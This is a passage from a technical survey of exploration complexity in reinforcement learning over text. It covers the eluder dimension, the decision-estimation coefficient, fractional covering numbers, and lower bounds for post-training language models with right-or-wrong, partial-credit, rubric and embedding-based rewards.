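The E2D bound is still far above 15 and grows with √T, because the strategy keeps exploring at a fixed rate after it has found the winner. A learner that also discards functions that contradict its data avoids this growth. Once only one function is left, the value of the game is zero and the learner stops exploring.

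Foster and colleagues mention similar "cheating code" problems, in which extra arms reveal the best arm directly. They also doubt that optimism can bound the DEC in general. The DEC includes the estimation error on the actions the learner is about to play, while confidence bounds reflect the error on actions it has already played. They leave open whether this difference is fundamental.

### Regret bounds from the star number

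The star number, which requires each action to be undetermined by all the others, is only 2 for thresholds. Write e for the eluder dimension and s for the star number, both at precision Δ. Foster and colleagues prove that, up to constants and for every Δ > 0,

dec_γ ≤ Δ + e · log²γ / γ and dec_γ ≤ Δ + s² · log²γ / γ.

Through E2D, these inequalities give regret bounds of order √(e · T · log|F|) for eluder dimension e and s · √(T · log|F|) for star number s, up to logarithms. For thresholds on 2²⁰ points, √e is 1,024 and s is 2, so the star-number bound is 512 times smaller. For the indicator class, s is at least n − 1, and the star-number bound is about 1,024 times larger than the eluder bound because it is linear in s, while the eluder bound grows only as √e. Adding the revealing actions makes the problem easier but lowers neither e nor s, so neither bound reflects the improvement.

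The proof uses Thompson sampling in the Bayesian version of the game, so the learner's action and the true best action have the same distribution ρ. The learner's loss depends on the estimate's error at the true function's best action, while the information the learner gains depends on the error at an independent draw from ρ. The disagreement coefficient bounds the effect of this mismatch.

To define the disagreement coefficient, fix a function g in F and consider the functions in F whose mean squared difference from g under ρ is at most ε². Let P be the probability that at least one of these functions differs from g by more than Δ at an action drawn from ρ. The coefficient is the largest value of P · Δ²/ε² over the allowed ranges of Δ and ε.

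For thresholds, the functions close to g have cutoffs close to g's. Together they differ from g only on two short stretches of actions, each with probability at most ε², so the disagreement coefficient is at most 2. For the indicator class with uniform ρ, each function differs from g on only two of the n actions, so ε² can be as small as 2/n. But together these functions differ from g on every action, so the coefficient is about n/2. In general, the coefficient is at most 4e and at most 4s².

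The contextual DEC is computed for one prompt at a time, so these inequalities involve only the eluder dimension or star number of the answers to a single prompt. In the earlier example with a million prompts and a risky answer, the eluder dimension is 1 for any single prompt but at least 999,999 over all prompt-answer pairs.

### Lower bounds from the DEC

A large eluder dimension can coexist with zero regret. A large DEC is much stronger evidence that a problem is hard, because it also gives a lower bound. Foster and colleagues prove that, for any class of models and any algorithm, some model in the class forces regret of order

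max over γ of min( dec_γ^loc · T, γ ), up to logarithms, for γ of order √T or more.

Here dec_γ^loc is a localised DEC, in which the opponent may choose only models whose best mean reward exceeds the reference model's by at most a small margin proportional to γ/T.

The proof turns a T-round algorithm into a single move in the one-round game. Running the algorithm on a reference model for T rounds and averaging the distributions it plays gives a distribution p over actions. The opponent can reply with a model M under which p loses at least the DEC plus γ times the average squared Hellinger distance between M and the reference. If the distance is small, the algorithm can't distinguish M from the reference, so it behaves similarly on both and loses about the DEC per round on M. If the distance is large, the algorithm has gathered information, but it has incurred regret of at least γ per unit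 of information.

Suppose each of K arms has mean reward 1/2 under the reference model, and each alternative model raises the mean of one arm by Δ. For any distribution p over arms, the loss averaged over the alternatives is about Δ. Each alternative differs from the reference on only one arm, so the average squared distance between them is about Δ²/K. Ignoring constants, the DEC is therefore at least Δ − γΔ²/K. This lower bound is largest at Δ = K/(2γ), where it equals K/(4γ), and the resulting regret bound is of order √(KT).

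The table compares the lower bounds that Foster and colleagues obtain from the DEC with the best possible rates, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Setting | Lower bound from the DEC | Best possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| K unrelated arms | √(KT) | √(KT) |
| K arms, best one ahead by ε | K/ε | K/ε |
| Linear rewards, d features | √(dT) | d√T |
| Lipschitz rewards, d dimensions | T^((d+1)/(d+2)) | T^((d+1)/(d+2)) |
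| ReLU rewards, d dimensions | exponential in d, up to T | exponential in d, up to T |

For ReLU rewards in dimension d ≥ 16, the localised DEC is at least the smaller of 1/8 and e^(d/8)/(24γ). It is therefore at least 1/8 for γ up to about 89,000 when d = 100, and for γ up to about 6 × 10⁵³ when d = 1,000. This agrees with the exponential lower bound that Dong and colleagues proved for noiseless rewards.

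The method also recovers an exponential lower bound for reinforcement learning when the value of acting optimally is a linear function of d features. If the environment is deterministic, the lower bound falls to d, which is the best possible rate.

For convex classes whose estimation complexity grows as T^q for some q < 1, the DEC also determines whether regret can grow more slowly than T^p for some p < 1. It can if the DEC falls faster than some positive power of 1/γ, and it cannot if the DEC falls more slowly than every such power.

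### Replacing the penalty with a constraint

The localised lower bound doesn't fully match the regret bound for E2D. The reference model in the lower bound must belong to the class, while E2D may use a weighted average of models as its estimate. The version of the lower bound for expected regret also needs stricter localisation, which can make the bound much too small.

*Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* removes both problems by changing how the game treats information. In the original game, the opponent pays γ for each unit of distance from the estimate. In the constrained DEC, the opponent pays nothing but must choose a model close to the estimate M̂:

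dec^c_ε(ℳ, M̂) = min over p, max over M in ℳ, of E[ f_M(a_M) − f_M(a) ], subject to E[ D²(M(a), M̂(a)) ] ≤ ε².

If no model satisfies the constraint, the value is zero. The constrained DEC of the class is the largest value over all estimates M̂ that are weighted averages of models in ℳ, where the opponent may choose either a model in ℳ or M̂ itself.

Suppose that ε² is about 1/T. Over T rounds, the distances between M and M̂ then add up to about 1, which is too little to distinguish the two models reliably. The paper shows that every algorithm has expected regret of at least order

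dec^c_ε · T, with ε of order √(1/T),

on some model in the class. An extended version of E2D has regret of order dec^c_ε · T with ε of order √(log|ℳ|/T). Both statements omit logarithms in T, and the upper bound assumes that the constrained DEC doesn't shrink too quickly with ε.

For K arms, the constrained DEC is of order ε√K. The upper bound on it follows from the original DEC, because the constrained DEC is at most dec_γ + γε² for any γ. With dec_γ = K/(4γ), the best γ gives ε√K. The resulting lower bound on regret is √(KT), and the upper bound on regret is √(KT · log|ℳ|). In general, though, the constrained DEC can be much smaller than the bound from the original DEC, so the two DECs are not equivalent.

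The only remaining difference between the two bounds is the estimation term log|ℳ|. The upper bound on the number of rounds a learner needs to reach a given average regret is larger than the lower bound by this factor. For a class of neural networks with a million 16-bit weights, log|ℳ| can be about 11 million, so the DEC could leave the required amount of feedback uncertain by that factor.

### When the estimation cost is unavoidable

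For linear rewards, estimation increases the number of rounds a learner needs. Reaching an average regret of Δ takes about d²/Δ² rounds. In *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024) attribute a factor of d/Δ² to exploration, which the DEC captures, and the remaining factor of d to estimation. With d = 1,000 and Δ = 0.1, the DEC lower bound is about 100,000 rounds, but the learner actually needs about 100 million. For K unrelated arms, by contrast, the DEC lower bound already gives the best possible rate, and the estimation term in the upper bound is unnecessary.

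The DEC lower bound misses the factor of d because it compares the reference model with one alternative at a time. A learner with d unknown weights has to find the right model among exponentially many alternatives, which is harder than ruling out any one of them.

Statisticians handle this with Fano's method. Suppose there are m possible models and no decision is good for two of them. Without data, a learner makes a good decision with probability at most 1/m, and it needs about log m units of information to do much better. But in most bandit problems, some decisions are good for many models, so this form of the method doesn't apply.

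Chen and colleagues replace 1/m with a probability ρ based on "ghost data", which come from a reference model unrelated to the true model. Here ρ is the probability that a decision the learner makes from ghost data is good for a true model drawn at random from a prior. If the real data are statistically close to the ghost data, the learner's chance of success on the real problem can't be much higher than ρ. This argument gives the DEC lower bounds when there is a single alternative model, and with many alternatives it gives the missing factor for linear rewards and hence the full d√T.

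The argument also leads to a new measure, the fractional covering number:

N(F, Δ) = min over p, max over f in F, of 1 / p(actions whose reward is within Δ of the best under f), where p is a probability distribution over actions.

Suppose a learner draws actions from a fixed distribution and ignores all feedback. N(F, Δ) is the average number of draws it needs to hit an action within Δ of the best, if it uses the best distribution and faces the least favourable function in F. The table gives N(F, 0.1) for the examples above, and the largest number of plays a sensible learner needs to settle on a best action when there is no noise.

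| Class with n = 2²⁰ | Eluder dimension | Fractional covering number | Plays needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1,048,576 | 1 | 0 |
| Indicators turned upside down | 1,048,575 | just above 1 | 1 |
| Indicators | 1,048,575 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |
| Indicators with 20 revealing actions | 1,048,575 | 1,048,576 | 20 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian noise of variance 1, the number of rounds needed for an average regret of Δ is at least of order log N(F, 2Δ) and at most of order N(F, Δ/2)/Δ², up to logarithms. The lower bound holds because each noisy reward gives the learner a bounded amount of information, and the learner has to raise its chance of success from 1/N to about 1/2. The upper bound holds because the learner can draw slightly more than N actions from p, so that at least one is probably good, and run an ordinary K-armed bandit algorithm on only those actions.

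The classes in the last two rows of the table have the same fractional covering number N, but one needs about n plays and the other about log₂ n. So no formula in N alone could close the exponential gap between these bounds. For the 100-token texts from earlier, log N can't exceed 1,082, because blind guessing succeeds at least once in 10⁴⁷⁰ draws on average. Knowing only N could therefore leave the number of rounds anywhere between about a thousand and more than 10⁴⁷⁰.

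### Which classes a learner can learn at all

The fractional covering number does at least determine whether any finite number of rounds is enough. Chen and colleagues show that a learner with noisy rewards can reach any average regret Δ > 0 in finite time, with a guarantee that covers the whole class, exactly when N(F, Δ) is finite for every Δ > 0. If one unknown point of the interval [0, 1] has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, N is infinite and learning is impossible. If the number of actions is finite, N is at most that number, so learning is always possible in this sense, even if it would take 10⁴⁷⁰ rounds.

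Chen and colleagues describe a result by Hanneke and Yang (2023) for rewards observed without noise. Hanneke and Yang constructed classes of real-valued reward functions for which the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) neither prove nor disprove that a learner can succeed. No combinatorial dimension can therefore characterise learnability in this setting, where a combinatorial dimension is a number, like the VC dimension, that depends only on patterns of values at finitely many points.

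The result doesn't conflict with the criterion for noisy rewards, because its proof relies on exact observations. A single exact real number can carry unlimited information in its digits, so the information limit behind the lower bound doesn't apply. But Hanneke and Yang showed that if noiseless rewards can take only two values, the maximin volume, which is 1/N, tightly determines how hard the class is to learn.

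### Combining exploration and estimation

Since the DEC measures exploration and log N measures a form of estimation, Chen and colleagues combine them. Let T_DEC(F, Δ) be the number of rounds that the constrained DEC alone implies, which is 1/ε² for the largest ε at which the constrained DEC is at most Δ. Up to logarithms, and under a mild condition on how fast the DEC shrinks, the number of rounds needed lies between

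max( T_DEC(F, Δ), log N(F, 2Δ) ) and T_DEC(co F, Δ) · log N(F, Δ/2),

where co F contains all weighted averages of functions in F. If F already contains its own averages, the upper bound is at most about the square of the lower one. Classes of this kind include unrelated arms, linear rewards, Lipschitz rewards and concave rewards.

Replacing log|F| with log N can make the bound much smaller. For concave rewards in d dimensions, the log covering number is exponential in d, while log N is only of order d up to logarithmic factors, because the learner needs to know only roughly where the function is highest, not its whole shape.

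The saving also matters when there are many prompts. A policy assigns an answer to every prompt, so with two answers and a million prompts there are 2^1,000,000 policies. But if the rewards are linear in d known features, and the weights and features both have length at most 1, the learner can pick a weight vector at random from a fine grid and play the best answer under it. If that vector is within Δ/2 of the true one, the policy's reward is within Δ of the best possible on every prompt. Then log N is at most d · log(1 + 4/Δ), which is about 37 for d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, however many prompts there are.

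Another way to reduce estimation in reinforcement learning is to estimate value functions, which predict the total future reward of an action, instead of a full model. A full model must predict every transition between states, which can be far more complicated. For bilinear classes, which have a certain low-rank structure, Foster and colleagues obtain guarantees whose estimation term depends only on the class of value functions. Outside these classes, their regret bounds mostly require the learner to estimate the full model.

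The combined bound can fail badly when averaging adds harder functions to the class, as happens in the example with revealing actions. Each original action can be paired with the one obtained by flipping every binary digit. An equal mixture of the pair's two reward functions gives a reward of 1/2 on both original actions and exactly 1/4 on every revealing action. These mixtures are identical on the revealing actions, so the learner again has to search among the original ones.

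When the estimate is the equally weighted average of all n functions, the DEC of the enlarged class is at least 1/4 − γ/(2n). For n = 2²⁰ and γ = 10,000, this is about 0.245, compared with at most 0.032 for the original class. The combined upper bound therefore grows with n even though 20 plays are enough. Chen and colleagues point out that we can't replace the DEC of the enlarged class with that of the original class, because the resulting bound would be false for some reinforcement learning problems with hidden states.

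## Reward functions over text for which both measures are enormous

In the example with revealing actions, averaging made the problem harder because it added reward functions to the class. If the set of actions stays fixed, adding functions cannot lower the eluder dimension or the DEC. By either measure, a class of rewards over text is therefore at least as hard as the hardest family of functions inside it, and an unrestricted class contains a very hard family.

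### Exact-match rewards

For each text s, there is a reward function that equals 1 on s and 0 on every other text. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which proposes a training method based on written critiques, describes this kind of reward as a needle in a haystack. If F contains such functions for n different texts, it contains the indicator class on n actions.

The eluder dimension of F is then at least n − 1, because F contains the indicator functions that give a sequence of that length, whatever other functions it contains.

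Enlarging F cannot lower the DEC, because the opponent has more functions to choose from while the learner's moves stay the same. The DEC of F therefore stays close to 1 until γ is comparable to n, as it does for the indicator class alone.

The eluder dimension never exceeds the number of actions, as Li and colleagues note. A class that contains the exact-match reward for every text comes within 1 of this limit, so it is about as hard as a set of unrelated arms. For the 100-token texts from earlier, its eluder dimension is about 10⁴⁷⁰.

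The rest of the reward function can be sensible. Suppose that n texts share the top score of 1/2 on some ordinary measure of quality, except that one of them earns 1 instead, and the learner doesn't know which. If the learner's estimate is the ordinary score, the value of the game is at least 1/2 − (1/2 + γ/4)/n, which is close to 1/2 for any γ much smaller than n. Knowing every text's ordinary score doesn't help the learner find the exception among the n texts. The star number is roughly the number of such one-text exceptions to a base function that the class allows.

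### A six-word passphrase

Suppose someone makes a passphrase by picking six words at random from a list of 7,776. The learner earns 1 for the right passphrase and 0 for anything else. There are 7,776⁶ ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ possible passphrases, and each defines one reward function.

The estimation term log|F| is 6 · ln 7,776, or about 54 nats (78 bits). This is small, since 78 yes-or-no questions would be enough if the learner could ask ones that each halved the remaining possibilities. The exploration term is about 2.2 × 10²³, because the eluder dimension is one less than the number of passphrases.

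The two quantities differ so much because a wrong guess reveals almost nothing. The first guess is nearly certain to fail, so its outcome gives only about 2.5 × 10⁻²² nats of information on average. At that rate, gaining 54 nats takes about 2 × 10²³ guesses. A learner that never repeats a guess needs about half as many on average, which would take 3.5 million years at a billion guesses per second.

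A better algorithm wouldn't help, because in T rounds a learner can try at most T of the n passphrases and so finds the right one with probability at most T/n. Its expected regret is therefore at least T · (1 − T/n), which after a billion rounds differs from the trivial bound T by less than one part in 10¹⁴. This problem is as hard as both measures indicate, unlike the problem with threshold rewards, which was easy despite its large eluder dimension.

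### Tasks marked only right or wrong

Many tasks for language models have this kind of reward. A program passes its tests or fails, and a final answer is correct or incorrect. Not all two-valued rewards are hard to learn. The eluder dimension of parities, for example, is at most the number of bits. The passphrase is hard because nearly every guess fails and each failure rules out only one possibility.

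The number of possible reward functions can be much smaller than the number of texts. Suppose the reward depends on one hidden fact, such as the user's birthday, and the learner earns 1 only for a message that names the right date and no other date. The learner has only 366 dates to try, however many ways there are to write the message, and the eluder dimension is 365.

This works because the learner can tell which date a message names before sending it. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) studies a bandit model of reasoning problems in which many chains of reasoning lead to each final answer and the reward depends only on the answer. The problem can still be as hard as if every chain were an unrelated arm. Regret depends on the number of answers, rather than the number of chains, only if what the learner finds out from one chain also applies to others with the same answer.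 If only one chain led to the right answer and the learner couldn't predict which, it would have to search among the chains, even with only ten possible answers.

A formal proof checker accepts or rejects each text, and rejects most of them, but the learner may have the checker's full code. The class F then contains a single function. Both measures are zero, even though finding a proof could take an impossibly long search, because neither measure counts computation. The measures are enormous only if the learner treats the checker as a black box and thinks any text could be the only one that passes.

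### Partial credit

A grader that gives credit for part of the passphrase can make the search much shorter. If the grader divides the six words into groups and reports whether each group is right, the learner can search for one group at a time.

| Words in each group | Number of groups | Guesses needed at most | Estimation cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2.2 × 10²³ | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 9.4 × 10¹¹ | 54 |
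| 2 | 3 | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 54 |
| 1 | 6 | 46,656 | 54 |

The estimation term is the same in every row because the number of possible passphrases doesn't change. Only the exploration term falls, from the product of the six list lengths to their sum. When the grader marks each word separately, the learner can do better than the sum by putting the same word in all six positions, which takes at most 7,776 guesses.

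Partial credit helps much less if it requires several correct words. Suppose the grader gives half marks for any three correct words and nothing for fewer. A learner that guesses at random then needs about 2.4 × 10¹⁰ guesses on average before it gets any reward.

Training on a sequence of easier tasks can have a similar effect. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) shows that this reduces the number of samples exponentially if a task splits into K stages and each stage needs only about the K-th root of the samples the whole task would need. The passphrase with separately marked words fits this pattern, since the sixth root of 2.2 × 10²³ is 7,776.

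In practice, the partial credit often comes from a learned model that scores unfinished answers, and its scores contain errors. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) considers methods that can sample the next token after any partial text and score partial texts with a reward model. It proves that, in the worst case, any such method needs time exponential in the length of the answer unless the reward model has a small Bellman error, meaning that its score for a partial text is close to the average score of the possible next steps.

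### One ReLU turns partial credit into exact match

Reward models are neural networks, and even a very small network can represent exact-match rewards. The argument that both measures are large therefore still applies when the class doesn't include every possible reward function.

Let m(a) be the number of correct words in guess a. This score is linear in 46,656 features, one for each combination of a position and a word. If the reward is m(a)/6, the reward class is linear and its eluder dimension is at most of order 46,656 · log(1/ε). But if the reward is

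max(m(a) − 5, 0),

it equals 1 when all six words are right and 0 otherwise. Applying a single ReLU to the same features raises the eluder dimension to about 2.2 × 10²³. For a text of 100 tokens, subtracting 99 from the number of matching tokens has the same effect.

A real reward model usually computes its score from an internal representation of the text, which has far fewer numbers than there are position-token pairs. The exponential lower bound for ReLU rewards still suggests a very large dimension. For a representation of 4,096 numbers, weights of length at most 1 and precision 0.1, the bound is about 10⁸¹⁵, more than the number of 100-token texts. But the bound assumes that the learner can play any point in the space. On real texts, the eluder dimension depends on how many of the hard points are representations of some text, which the size of the network alone doesn't determine.

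### Lower bounds for language models

Recent papers prove similar results for models that write one token at a time. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a model with a vocabulary of k tokens and answers of N tokens. Each prompt has a single correct answer, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other.

Their model has fixed features and a vector of weights to learn, and some weight vector scores the correct next token above every other by a margin μ at every step of the correct answer. Even with this structure, they show that in the worst case any learner that gets one reward per prompt makes at least of order kᴺ/(μ²N) mistakes over a long enough run. A simple policy-gradient method, which samples answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely, comes within a factor of about N of this bound when it samples uniformly. Linear token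 scores don't make the reward linear. They help the learner reuse a correct answer it has already found, but they don't help it find the first one.

If the learner instead gets a reward after each token, showing whether the answer is correct so far, the number of reward queries needed for an error rate of ε falls from order (kᴺ + 1/ε)/μ² to order (Nk + 1/ε)/μ², ignoring logarithmic factors. For k = 7,776 and N = 6, kᴺ and Nk are the first and last guess counts in the passphrase table.

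A pretrained model, however, doesn't start from uniform guesses. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that about (1/α + 1/ε)/μ² reward queries are enough if the starting model gives the correct answer with probability α. But α falls quickly as the answer gets longer. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 writes a particular 100-token answer about once in 38,000 attempts, while at 0.5 per token it would need about 10³⁰ attempts.

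The likelihood quantile covers all prompts at once. It is the value of α that the model exceeds on all but a fraction ε of prompts. When this quantile is as small as k⁻ᴺ, reducing the error below ε takes exponentially many reward queries in the worst case. Better pretraining doesn't solve this in general. With fewer than about 1/(μ²ε) labelled examples, no pretraining method can guarantee a larger quantile, and with many more, the pretrained model already has an error of about ε.

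Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count reward queries and samples from the model separately. They agree that without further assumptions a learner can't do better than try all the responses. If the reward is linear in d features, however, about d²/ε² reward queries are enough, even if the starting model almost never produces a good answer. The number of samples from the model can still be enormous. In the worst case it is at least of order

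min( C, exp(R/β) ),

where C is the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any response above its probability under the starting model, and R is the largest possible reward. The number β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

This penalty can make the passphrase problem easy by changing the goal. Suppose the starting model guesses uniformly, R = 1 and β = 0.1. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty gives the right passphrase a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁹, so a learner that never finds it is already close to the optimum. The best policy gives the passphrase a probability of at least one half only if β is below about 1/54.

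How a learner can sample also matters. Rege (2026), in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, considers a model that slightly prefers the right next token as long as everything so far is right, and guesses uniformly after the first mistake. With two possible tokens, 100 steps, and a probability of 0.6 for the right token, a learner that must start every sample from the beginning needs at least 3 × 10²¹ samples to identify the last step reliably, even if it sees all the model's probabilities along the way. If it can return to a partial answer and sample the next token repeatedly, it can recover the whole sequence with probability 95% from about 38,000 samples, because the model's preferences then act as partial credit. Rege proves that the same change in access can also make an exponential difference when training uses only a reward for the finished answer.

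### What the worst case leaves out

These lower bounds prove that some reward functions over text are infeasible to learn, but not that the rewards people use are among them. In the theorems of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, the prompt distribution and the correct answers can be chosen to be the worst possible for a given learner. A real collection of mathematics problems doesn't depend on the learner.

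The monotonicity argument has the same weakness. It shows that F is at least as hard as its hardest part, even if the true reward lies in an easy part. Adding exact-match rewards to a linear class makes both measures enormous without changing the true reward. A large value may therefore mean only that the learner knows too little to exclude strange reward functions.

Pretraining supplies some of that knowledge. A passphrase chosen with dice is hard to guess because all 2.2 × 10²³ possibilities are equally likely. If the passphrase were a line from one of a million well-known songs with 50 lines each, there would be at most 50 million candidates, and a language model could list the famous ones first. Unlike the Bayesian version of the DEC, the eluder dimension and the worst-case DEC ignore such differences in probability unless the learner removes the unlikely functions from F.

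### What success in training shows

Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards has improved language models in mathematics and programming, but this is only weak evidence that the reward functions have a small eluder dimension. In the model of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, the reward for every prompt is an exact match, and training still succeeds quickly wherever the starting model has a reasonable chance of writing the correct answer. If that chance is 1 in 20, the learner sees a success after about 20 samples, whether there are a thousand possible answers or 10⁴⁷⁰. Success of this kind is evidence that α is not tiny.

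Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu illustrate this with a synthetic task that has 32 kinds of prompt and answers of 128 tokens. On four of the kinds, the starting model's chance of a correct answer was below 10⁻¹². Training on about four million samples with right-or-wrong rewards left that chance near zero on all four, while training with rewards for each token raised its average across them. With roughly 128,000 samples for each kind of prompt, even one correct answer on any of the four was extremely unlikely, which largely explains the failure of right-or-wrong rewards.

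They also compared Qwen3-8B, an open language model trained for reasoning, with its pretrained version on 500 mathematics problems, drawing 64 answers per problem from each. The trained model did better on many problems, but both models failed every attempt at the hardest ones. But 64 attempts can miss a small chance of success. A model that solves a problem 4% of the time would fail all 64 about once in 14 such tests.

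Researchers disagree about how much this kind of training can improve a model. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite Yue and colleagues (2025), among others, as evidence that it mostly makes existing good answers more likely, and Wen and colleagues (2026) for the view that it can genuinely improve on the starting model.

Stronger evidence for a small dimension would be success on prompts where the starting model was very unlikely to find a good answer in any of its samples, and had no partial credit or easier prompts to learn from. If easier prompts helped, that would show that the reward has structure across prompts, but the per-prompt DEC depends on structure among the answers to a single prompt.

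If a model never improves on a hard prompt during training, that is also only weak evidence that the reward function has a large eluder dimension, because the training method may explore badly. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi describe a lower bound for online DPO, a common method that samples answers from the current model and trains on their scores. Even when the reward depends on only a few features, online DPO may need as many reward queries as it takes to find a good answer by chance. A variant with an exploration bonus needs only about d²/ε² queries on the same problems, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently in general.

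## Structure that could make the measures small for text, and what has been measured

The count of d²/ε² reward queries holds only if the reward is linear in d known features. Such an assumption excludes exact-match rewards, so the number of possible texts no longer matters. Other candidate assumptions are that the reward depends on a short list of grading criteria, is smooth in an embedding, or has low rank. These assumptions lead to very different dimensions, and rewards over real text satisfy each only approximately, if at all.

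### A linear score on top of a language model

Many reward models have a linear last step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of answers, then train the language model to score well under it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual design. A transformer reads the prompt x and the answer y and turns them into a list of numbers φ(x, y), such as its hidden state at the final token. The reward is the weighted sum ⟨η, φ(x, y)⟩, with weights η learned in training. The list has 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

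If φ is fixed and the true reward is exactly linear in it, the results for linear bandits apply with d equal to the width of this list. The eluder dimension is of order d log(1/ε) and the DEC is of order d/γ. Reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about d²/0.01 rounds, which is 1.7 billion scored answers for a width of 4,096 and 15 billion for 12,288.

These numbers fall sharply if the features vary mostly along a few directions. Suppose the feature vectors fill an ellipsoid whose i-th axis has half-length 1/i, and the weights have length at most 1. At precision 0.1, the information-gain bound on the eluder dimension is then about 250, however wide the layer is. If the feature vectors instead fill the unit ball in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 92,000.

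The ellipsoid has to contain the feature vector of every text the learner could write, not only typical ones. A direction that hardly varies among ordinary answers still contributes fully to the dimension if the vector for some odd string of tokens points along it. So a spectrum computed from ordinary answers could make the dimension look much smaller than it is.

The features are also rarely fixed, because developers usually attach a linear layer to a language model and then train the whole network. The learner therefore doesn't know φ in advance, and the class contains every reward function that some setting of the weights can produce. As in the ReLU examples, even one nonlinear unit can make the eluder dimension exponential in the width.

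Freezing the features avoids this but keeps whatever they contain. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) warns that the reward model may inherit signals from the language model that are unrelated to people's preferences, and amplify them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that the standard linear layer produces a single score with no estimate of its uncertainty. An exploring learner needs such an estimate to decide what to try.

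### A rubric of twenty criteria

Suppose a grader checks each answer against 20 yes-or-no criteria, and the learner can run the same checks before it answers. Each answer then reduces to one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns of passes and failures. The eluder dimension depends on how the grader combines the 20 results.

If the reward is a weighted sum with unknown weights, it is linear in 20 features, and the eluder dimension is 20 up to a logarithmic factor. If the reward can be any function of the pattern, the patterns are unrelated arms and the dimension is 1,048,576. In between, the grader might also weight pairs or triples of criteria, for example by rewarding a citation only if it is both relevant and accurate. The table uses the rate √(dT ln K) for the weighted sums and √(KT) for the last row, with K = 2²⁰ patterns, and omits constants and other logarithms.

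| What the grader can weigh | Unknown weights | Rounds for average regret 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single criteria | 20 | 28,000 |
| Single criteria and pairs | 210 | 290,000 |
| Single criteria, pairs and triples | 1,350 | 1.9 million |
| Any combination | 1,048,576 | 100 million |

Even the number in the last row is small compared with the number of texts. But the learner can do much better than the eluder dimension implies. Suppose we know only that passing another check never lowers the reward. As with the threshold rewards from earlier, the eluder dimension is still the number of actions, 1,048,576. But a text that passes all 20 checks is optimal under every reward function, so the DEC is zero if the learner can write one.

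Criteria often conflict, though. For example, an answer can't be as short as possible and also cover every objection. If no text can pass more than ten of the 20 checks, the reward could be 1 for texts that pass one particular set of ten and 0 for all others. There are 184,756 such sets, so the learner faces a class of 184,756 indicator functions.

All of this assumes the learner can tell in advance which criteria a text meets. That is easy for "under 200 words" but not for "the argument is sound" or "this reader will find it funny". The rubric also has to include everything that affects the grade.

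### Smoothness in an embedding

An embedding maps each text to a point in space, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The points may occupy only a thin region of that space, whose intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe it. It is natural to assume that rewards are 1-Lipschitz in this space, so that nearby texts have similar rewards.

If the intrinsic dimension is 20, the earlier Lipschitz rate gives regret of order T^(21/22), and average regret falls as T^(−1/22). Reducing the average to 0.1 takes about 10²² rounds, or about 100 noisy trials in each of 10²⁰ cells of width 0.1. At a billion scored answers per second, this would take about 300,000 years.

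The number of rounds is about 10^(d+2) for intrinsic dimension d, so two dimensions would need about 10,000 rounds and five would need about ten million. But five numbers seem unlikely to describe everything that makes one answer better than another. This rate is the best possible for Lipschitz rewards, so improving on it requires a stronger assumption.

Even this weak form of smoothness often fails for text. "This drug is safe in pregnancy" and "This drug is not safe in pregnancy" differ by one word, and an embedding based on topic may place them very close together. If two texts lie 0.01 apart and their rewards differ by 1, the reward changes 100 times as fast as we assumed, and the number of cells grows by a factor of 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰. A better embedding would separate the two sentences, but whoever trains it must already know which differences matter to the grader.

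### Low rank in language models

Experiments give evidence of low-dimensional structure in language models, though not directly in rewards. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) arranges a model's logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token, in a large matrix. Each row corresponds to a history h, the text so far, and each column to a continuation f followed by a candidate token z. The entry is the logit of z after the model has read h and then f, minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

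If this matrix has rank d, every entry is an inner product ⟨φ(h), ψ(f, z)⟩ of two lists of d numbers, where φ(h) depends only on the history and ψ(f, z) only on what follows it.

Golowich and colleagues computed the singular values of the matrix for OLMo-7b, an open model with about seven billion parameters. They used around 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia, with 50 likely tokens for each continuation. The singular values measure how much each successive direction contributes to the matrix, and the i-th value was roughly proportional to i^(−0.536). Most of the other trained models and datasets they tried also gave decay exponents slightly above 0.5, while an untrained model gave 0.374.

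When the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed rank achieves any given average accuracy, however large the matrix grows. Below 0.5, the rank has to grow in proportion to the matrix. The exponent hardly changed between smaller and larger parts of the matrix, which suggests it may hold for the full matrix over all texts.

Even with an exponent just above the threshold, a good approximation can still require an enormous rank. The relative error of the best rank-r approximation falls as r^(0.5 − 0.536) = r^(−0.036), so halving the error requires multiplying the rank by about 230 million. This estimate may be too pessimistic in practice, since the fitted exponent leaves out the largest singular value. Golowich and colleagues also compared the next-token probabilities directly and found that the approximation error fell steadily between ranks 5 and 500.

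Low rank also has practical consequences. In one experiment, researchers expressed a prompt as a linear combination of unrelated or even nonsensical prompts, then used the model's logits on those prompts to continue the original one. The continuations were closer to the model's real behaviour than those from several baselines, including an earlier training checkpoint of the same model.

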